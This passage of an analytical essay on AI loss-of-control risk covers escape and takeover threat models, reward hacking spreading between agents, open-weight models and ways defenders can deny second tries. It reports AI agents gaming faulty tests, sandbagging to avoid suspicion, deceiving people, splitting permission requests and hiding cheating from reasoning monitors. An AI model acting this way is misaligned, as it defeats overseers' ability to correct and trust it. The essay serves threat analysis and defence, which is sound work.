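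Finally, an AI may be able to split a large step into small ones that people could reverse. If an agent asked for control of a company's whole network, people would probably refuse and investigate. Suppose instead that ten minor permissions would give it the same control, and that it keeps asking for each one after refusals. If people grant each request half the time, and each refusal has a 1% chance of ending the attempts, the agent has a 91% chance of getting all ten. If each refusal has a 10% chance of ending the attempts, the agent's chance falls to 39%.

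People may make splitting easier than these figures suggest. Bollinger and colleagues found that as agents prove useful, their operators check the work less critically and gradually hand over decisions they never intended to give up. But people can still withdraw ten permissions as long as they control the system that grants them. To gain power that nobody could win back, the agent would at some point have to take that control away, and that step may not divide into harmless pieces.

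### Cheating that spreads between agents

Having many copies helps an AI much more if the copies learn from one another. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared their discoveries on a message board, but this is hard to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The agents that read the messages may therefore have been more inclined to join in than the rest.

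*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) largely avoids this problem by controlling what agents saw. "Reward hacking" here means passing an automatic check by cheating. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to work around the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could act honestly by handing in correct code that failed or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to satisfy the faulty test.

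In most of the 17 experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' submitted code. The record usually labelled code "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it hadn't. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played, and about four in five used GPT-5.6 Luna. The table gives results for that model unless otherwise noted.

| What some agents saw | Cheated without seeing it | Cheated after seeing it |
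|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat by a teammate | 44% | 96% |
| The same, with GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| The same, with GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem in the same conversation | 32% | 70% |
| Only the notes of an agent that had seen an accepted cheat | 32% | 39% |
| Unlabelled code from at least one cheating neighbour, in networks of 256 agents | 2% | 44% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Other Anthropic models may not behave this way, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

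The agents seem to have learnt from a cheat both that cheating was allowed and how to do it. With no example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when told in a single sentence that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. But permission can't be the whole explanation, because when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw the rejected code still cheated. The agents may also have learnt from honest failures. Of those that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those that saw an empty record.

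In the networks, each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

The experiments don't show that agents seek power or would help each other to get it. These agents were trying to pass a test. They gained no money, computing power or access by cheating, and they had no overseer to hide from. Vaid also gave most of them the shared record and the first cheat, whereas agents trying to escape would have to find both for themselves.

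The cheats were also easy. An agent that had seen one needed only a few lines of code to do the same, so permission and a rough idea were enough. A method of copying weights past a security team would be much harder to pass on, particularly if all earlier attempts had failed. The study is therefore good evidence that one agent's success can change what others do within minutes and without retraining, but much weaker evidence that they would get better at a difficult step.

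### Models with no developer's systems to leave

An AI that runs on downloaded weights doesn't have to escape from its developer. Once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face alone, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). The developer can't see what those copies are doing, and users can remove the safeguards.

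Stolen weights would have nearly the same effect. If a thief shared them with only a few people, the authorities might still be able to stop the weights from spreading. But *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy. A human thief could thus complete the hardest step in the chain for the AI without meaning to.

Open-weight models can also make failed attempts cheap. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one attempt with Opus 4.6 costs as much as about 71 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far into the network. It occasionally refused other hacking tasks, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times.

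People who download a model's weights can normally switch the model off, so having the weights outside a company is not yet loss of control. It would become loss of control if those people let the model run freely and nobody else could stop it.

The main protection is that open-weight models are less capable than the leading closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on a single index on 3 December. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 points, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

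Other measures give a longer lag. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. Hacking ability matters more for most of the steps here, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in October. AISI had estimated four to seven months for the models it tested in the summer, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Public benchmarks may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison made some time after January 2025, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones.

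These figures all compare open-weight models with closed models that the public can use, so the lag behind the companies' unreleased models is longer. If the lag behind public closed models stays between three and seven months, an ability that first appears in one of them in December 2026 will appear in a downloadable model between March and July 2027. Stopping a leading model from copying itself to outside computers would then give defenders a few months to prepare for an open-weight model with similar abilities.

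### How defenders take away second tries

Defenders can turn a repeatable step into a one-shot step by making one failure reduce the chance that later attempts succeed. Suppose an AI has a method that works on one company in ten. If it can try the method on ten companies that don't share information, it has a 65% chance of at least one success. If the first company to stop it warns the other nine in time for them all to block the method, the chance falls to 10%.

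Some companies already share information of this kind. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members of this industry body have had a voluntary agreement since March 2025 to tell each other about flaws in models, attempts to access them without authorisation, and dangerous capabilities, including autonomy. The Forum plans to try the arrangement with other leading developers. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, as Muncaster (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

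Other companies would benefit most from hearing about attempts that failed before anyone was hurt, but the reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly leave such attempts out. The states use the same definition of a reportable incident, and three of its four categories require actual harm, as Arnold and Llerena point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face break-in qualifies, and Fischer and Presta think no breakout so far has clearly qualified. OpenAI has said that it will regularly publish reports on its own incidents, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

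A repair prevents second tries only where someone has installed it. A company that runs a closed model can correct every copy at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can't make users adopt an update. With ordinary software, a repair can temporarily help attackers, because they can study it to find the weakness. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 studied repairs to the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

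Checks on buyers of computing power can also mean that one failure puts other attempts at risk, because one suspicious account may expose the rest. Bollinger and colleagues think the most reliable way to detect a rogue agent at present is through traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models, with billing data as a second source. But these companies are not the ones currently watching for loss of control, and their records don't cover models on privately owned chips. For those models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests indirect signs, such as patterns of misuse on similar closed models.

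The most direct measure is to stop a run at the first alert. Vaid's results suggest that speed matters. After an honest teammate posted a warning about a cheat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, but 82% did if it was already marked as accepted. Since many agents copied even rejected cheats, a company that stops a run should probably also delete any notes the agents left where others could find them.

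Stopping at every alert wastes running time because most alerts are likely to be false. If a company had 50 serious alerts a month and each pause lasted half a day, its projects would lose a combined 25 days of running time. A company in a race would be tempted to raise the threshold for stopping. The rule also works only for attempts that somebody notices. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that companies tightened their restrictions quickly after the summer's breakouts, but that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

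### The whole chain in numbers

A made-up example shows how much these changes matter. Suppose an AI has a 99% chance of getting enough money, 98% of getting computing power and 95% of finding helpers, since it can keep trying at all three. It has a 20% chance of leaving its developer's systems and a 5% chance of winning an open bid for control. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing the chain is

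0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.05 ≈ 0.9%

| Change to the example | Chance of completing the chain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9% |
| The first three steps always succeed | 1.0% |
| The AI gets five independent, unnoticed tries at leaving | 3.1% |
| The same five tries, but each failure has a 50% chance of ending them | 1.5% |
| The chance of winning the open bid doubles to 10% | 1.8% |
| The AI has open weights and doesn't need to leave | 4.6% |

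The AI gains almost nothing by getting better at the steps it can already repeat, but a great deal from extra tries at leaving. Defenders, however, could nearly halve the chance of the whole chain, to 0.5%, if they cut the AI's chance of finding helpers from 95% to 50%. The last row assumes that an open-weight model is as capable as the closed one. If being several months behind the closed model cut its chance of winning the open bid from 5% to 1%, the chance of the whole chain would fall back to 0.9%.

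Real steps are not independent, so multiplying their separate chances can give an answer that is too low or too high. It can be too low when the same skills help with several steps. Suppose there is an even chance that the AI is either very capable, with a 40% chance of leaving and a 10% chance of winning the bid, or incapable of both. The averages are still 20% and 5%, but the chance of completing the chain is 1.8%, twice as high as before, because an AI that has left is probably the capable kind.

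Discovery has the opposite effect. If defenders notice half of all escapes and then prepare well enough to cut the open bid's chance of success to 1%, the AI's chance of completing the chain falls from 0.9% to 0.6%. Repeated tries at one step also help less when they share a cause of failure. If there is a 50% chance that no way out exists, and otherwise each try has a 40% chance of success, five tries raise the chance of completing the chain to 2.1% instead of 3.1%.

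## What planning adds when there is no second try

In the made-up chain of steps above, an AI gained most from doing better at the steps it had little chance to repeat. Planning can improve the first attempt at such a step, because the AI can find out that an idea is bad before acting on it.

### Mistakes that cost nothing

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that people can let their hypotheses die in their place. An animal that misjudges the thickness of ice may drown, but a person can work out beforehand that the ice is too thin and decide not to cross it.

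Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, built on this in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) by describing four kinds of creature.

| Creature | How it finds out what works | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Its behaviour is fixed from birth, and evolution keeps the versions that survive | Its life |
| Skinnerian | It tries actions and repeats those that bring a reward | Whatever the action costs, which may be its life |
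| Popperian | It first tries actions in an inner model of its surroundings | Nothing, if the inner model reveals the error |
| Gregorian | It also borrows tools for thinking from others, above all words | Nothing, if what it borrows is sound |

Suppose a creature finds ten kinds of mushroom, three of them deadly. A Skinnerian creature that picks one at random has a 30% chance of dying at its first meal, and if it dies, it can't learn from the mistake. A Popperian creature that recognises two of the deadly kinds picks from the other eight, so even its incomplete knowledge cuts the risk by more than half, to 12.5%.

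Researchers in reinforcement learning make a similar distinction between model-free and model-based methods. The "model" here is a world model, meaning anything that predicts what an action will lead to. A model-free method has none. It keeps a score for each action and adjusts the score after each try:

new score = old score + r × (result − old score)

where r sets how fast it learns. Suppose an action usually gains 10 points but has a 5% chance of a disaster that costs 1,000. There is a 60% chance that the first ten tries all go well, and the method will have a good opinion of the action until its luck runs out. When the disaster comes, with r at 0.1, the score drops from 10 to −91 and the method avoids the action from then on. But it has already lost the 1,000 points, and if the disaster ended the game, the new score would be of no use.

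A model-based method can work out the value of the action without trying it:

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−1,000) = −40.5

An agent that plans rejects an action that would lead to disaster at once, provided its world model includes that outcome. It needs a source for that knowledge, such as records of other attempts or an understanding of the system it is acting on.

### Why a planner needs an accurate model of its opponent

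If the world model in this example put the chance of disaster at 0.5% instead of 5%, the planner would estimate the action's value at about 5 points and take it.

Searching harder for a good plan doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse, because the search may find plans that work only in the world model. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained agents inside a learned imitation of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs. An agent trained in the most predictable version, where the monsters rarely fired, survived there for an average of 2,086 time steps but lasted only 193 in the real game, slightly less than an agent that moved at random. An agent trained in a less predictable version averaged 918 steps there and 1,092 in the real game. So a planner may do better if its world model allows for error.

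The earlier formula for an imperfect checker also applies to imagined attempts. Suppose 1% of the plans an AI can think of would work, and its world model correctly predicts success for 90% of those. The chance that a plan predicted to succeed would actually work then depends mostly on how often the model also predicts success for plans that would fail.

| Share of bad plans that look good | Chance that a good-looking plan works |
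|---|---|
| 10% | 8% |
| 1% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90% |

Imagining a million plans instead of a hundred would not change these figures. The AI would need a better world model.

An opponent is harder to model than a lock, since the AI has to predict what people will notice, conclude and do. Suppose a plan depends on ten such reactions. If the AI has a 90% chance of predicting each one correctly, it has a 35% chance of getting all ten right. At 99%, the chance is 90%. The AI can recover from a wrong prediction if it notices the mistake in time, but defenders who have discovered the AI may keep quiet about it while they prepare. They can also change their methods, which may make the AI's earlier predictions out of date.

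### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The Frontier Risk Report provides the most direct evidence on whether AI agents can plan against such an opponent. METR assessed models for the report between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR read their models' unedited written reasoning and gave it private information about how staff used and monitored the models.

To judge whether agents could start a rogue deployment, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, and what the companies reported about their own use of agents. One challenge was to hack METR's infrastructure, and another was to work out how to imitate sunlight. METR also drew on an exercise in which one of its researchers spent three weeks at Anthropic playing a rogue model.

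Agents did well on some software work where progress was easy to check, including rebuilding an existing program, looking for flaws and making code run faster. On MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR developed with the research group Epoch AI, agents have to recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. They could complete some tasks that would take a person weeks.

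The agents did much worse where it was difficult or risky to use what METR calls hill-climbing, which means making many small attempts, seeing at once whether each one helped, and building on those that did. In those cases, they often made errors of judgement that a competent person would probably have avoided. Besides the weaknesses in strategy, stealth and modelling adversaries described earlier, they were poor at judging which strategies would work against a company's defences.

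Planning matters for a rogue deployment, according to the 80,000 Hours episode on the report, because an agent has to get a long series of things right without one catastrophic mistake to spread and survive for weeks. If people investigate, all the traces it has left must also be consistent with one another.

This helps explain why METR considered small rogue deployments plausible, but not robust ones. An agent could start a small deployment largely with the permissions and tools it already had, but to keep it going through an investigation, the agent would have to predict what the investigators would do. The result of the $5,000 earning test, in which the agent had to choose its own way of making money, is consistent with this.

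The agents showed some awareness of their overseers. 80,000 Hours describes a model that obtained the answers to its task and deliberately submitted an imperfect solution, because a perfect score might make people suspicious. The model was planning against an opponent, but only one step ahead. METR found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to get through hard tasks, but it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. It is hard to tell from this whether the agents were unable to plan for long-term power or didn't want to.

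The assessment had other limits. Each company could remove private information or withdraw without the public knowing. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and did not consider central. The models are now at least nine months old, and METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

Anthropic made a similar judgement about later models. The argument in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, begins with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The first limitation it lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes. METR staff reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They call their review relatively lightweight and base it only on the report, so it checks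 Anthropic's reasoning without testing the models again.

### How well language models plan

Language models can plan in hidden computation, at least over short distances. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku while it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote the first word of the second line, they found internal activity that stood for "rabbit" and "habit", and the finished line ended in "rabbit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they inserted activity for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

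The researchers found that the model represented more than one possible ending for the line and wrote towards one of them. They had expected it to choose each word as it came. But the plan covered fewer than a dozen words, and nobody was trying to stop the model from finding a rhyme.

Longer plans were difficult for AI models until recently. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview on block-stacking puzzles. The model solved 98% of the standard puzzles, but only 53% when the actions were given meaningless names. It solved 24% of the puzzles that needed at least 20 steps.

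Models of late 2026 do far better than earlier models on games that call for planning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, and beat the human baseline for efficient use of actions on 96% of the levels. Exploring mostly by trial and error would take more actions, so this is fairly good evidence of thinking before acting. The strategy game Slay the Spire is closer to a one-shot step, because a player who dies has to start the whole run again. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that within six months the best models had gone from struggling with the game to winning more than 90% of runs at base difficulty.

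Open-ended work has given weaker results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) examined whether agents could invent a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent paper that the agents had never seen. Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found in November that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task.

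| Test | Best results | How it differs from a one-shot step against people |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra: 99.9% | The designers fixed the rules in advance |
| Slay the Spire, base difficulty | Over 90% of runs won | The game displays what each enemy will do next |
| Epoch AI's own work | Claude Fable 5.2: 82%; GPT-6.2 Astra: 65% | A mistake loses marks and nothing else |
| Inventing a technique | 15% of the human method's gain | Agents could run many experiments |

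The results in the last row suggest that poor feedback is not the only reason agents fail, and that they also seem to have difficulty choosing a good direction. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments and could measure the results, but found nothing close to the human method.

Hong's findings about how the models worked are perhaps more informative than the scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent that settles for its first idea has hardly planned, and one that compares several ideas loses the benefit of comparing them if it favours its own.

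An agent can also misunderstand the effects of its own actions. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same tests, in which GPT-6 Astra set a text limit so low that 22% of the runs in its experiment could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. If an AI made the same kind of mistake about defenders, it would base its next plan on a false picture of them.

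METR's later assessment supports the same conclusion. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes November tests of public models on abilities relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress continued on tasks that a computer can check, but that METR staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

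None of these later tests measures how well an AI can plan in secret while people are looking for it, and skill at designing an evaluation is at best a rough guide to this ability. The Slay the Spire results also show how quickly a weakness can disappear. The evidence supports the view that judgement lags behind other abilities, but it isn't enough to predict how long the lag will last.

### Four ways to manage without a plan

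An AI with poor judgement might still get through a one-shot step if something else could do the work of planning.

Practice in training may let a system act well without planning. A good driver brakes for a child without comparing options, because experience has taught them to. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), David Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, with and without its ability to look ahead. Its rating was 3,055 without that ability, close to that of an earlier version that had beaten the European champion, and 5,185 when it could look ahead. Practice alone had produced professional strength, although planning still added a great deal.

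But the practice consisted of 29 million games against itself. This was possible because losing a game does no harm and the rules of Go never change. An AI can practise hacking or persuasion in training, and so acquire many of the skills a takeover would need. But it has no record of millions of takeover attempts to learn from, and an imitation built for practice would have the same kind of faults as the imitation fireball game. Models also seem to gain little from practice after training. When Epoch AI had them play a complex board game repeatedly, it saw little evidence that they learnt from experience (*The Epoch Brief*, 8 July 2026).

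A person or a second AI could also supply the plan. Dennett's Gregorian creatures routinely rely on others in this way, and the criminals described earlier planned for Claude when they chose its targets and checked its results. An AI with a capable human partner could therefore be dangerous without planning well itself. It could also find ideas in published scenarios, though defenders can read those too.

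Help from outside mostly moves the planning to somebody else, and the AI still has to recognise a good plan when it receives one. If one of ten plans would work, picking at random gives it a 10% chance of success. If it correctly judges 80% of good plans and 80% of bad ones, a plan it approves has a 31% chance of working. An AI as poor at judging strategies as the ones METR tested would get little from good advice. A second copy of the same model would probably share its blind spots. A human partner would also have only one try at something nobody has done before, and could report the AI or get caught.

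When the target is software, rehearsing on a copy of it is the most promising substitute for a second try. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They trained a program by having it practise against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by building a position that KataGo evaluated wrongly, even though weak human players could beat it.

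The same attacking program won only about 6% of its games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 4% against a third. A rehearsed attack may therefore depend on details that a slightly different target doesn't share. Suppose an AI rehearses on a copy until its attack works 97% of the time, but there is an even chance that defenders have since changed the real system, in which case the attack works 5% of the time. The real attempt then has a 51% chance of success. An AI can't copy a government or a security team, so it has to rehearse on an imitation of how people behave. Rehearsal is a form of planning, since the trials take place in a model of the world. The AI doesn't have to think everything through, but its model has to be as accurate as it would for any other kind of planning.

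Finally, there may be so many AIs that one of them succeeds by luck. As with the 1,000 copies that each try once to escape, this works only if enough of them try before people stop the rest.

Luck is also of little help with a long series of decisions. If a takeover required 20 correct choices and an AI had an even chance of getting each one right, it would succeed about once in a million times, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 such AIs would succeed is about 0.1%. An AI that got each choice right 90% of the time would succeed 12% of the time. Fairly modest planning can therefore raise the chance of success more than a very large number of blind attempts.

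Still, luck is the hardest of the four to dismiss over a long period, because people would face the combined risk of all the bids, even if each one were a poor gamble for the AI. If there were one bid a year with a 1% chance of success, and people neither prevented later bids nor got better at resisting them, the chance of at least one success in 30 years would be 26%.

### When the case for planning holds

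The case for planning is strongest when four conditions hold together. Each one removes a substitute.

| Condition | What the AI could do instead if it did not hold |
|---|---|
| The target is unique | Try the same method elsewhere until it works |
| The opponent adapts | Rely on practice or a borrowed plan, because what worked before would work again |
| There is no safe feedback | Rehearse on a copy, or make small tests that nobody notices |
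| Failure is final | Learn from the failure and try the same target again |

A single missing condition can weaken the case, as with the agent that practises unseen on its own copy of a program. The conditions are also matters of degree. For example, defenders who take a month to react count as adaptive opponents only in attacks that last longer than a month.

Even when all four hold, planning doesn't guarantee success. If no plan available to an AI has more than a 5% chance of success, even the best planner can't do better than 5%. But a good planner can recognize that its odds are poor and wait. A worse planner might act anyway and give people a warning.

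### Plans that people can read

An AI that plans at length may have to write its plan down. A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of reasoning it can do before producing the next token. To reason for longer, it writes down an intermediate result, reads it back and continues. METR concluded that none of the four companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning, in which each step depends on the last, without writing them out. A model can plan a rhyme without writing anything down, but it probably can't plan how to survive a month of investigation that way.

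Planning gives overseers a chance to discover what an AI intends before it acts. The METR researcher who played a rogue model at Anthropic could get past the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR found that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Models of early 2026 largely could not keep such thoughts private the way a person can.

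An agent that can use trial and error, such as by trying one password after another, needs no written strategy. People reading its reasoning therefore have much less to find, and they have to notice the attempts instead. This means that monitoring written reasoning helps most at steps that an AI has to get right the first time.

The protection depends on how developers build and train their models. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating. After enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. The four companies told METR that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look readable. This makes it more likely that the text reflects what the models are doing. A design that reasoned at length in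 numbers instead of words would remove the protection.

Overseers can read a model's reasoning only while it runs on systems they control. Once a copy runs on someone else's machines, it can write out its plans in full without the developer seeing them, so the best opportunity to read an escape plan is before the AI carries it out.
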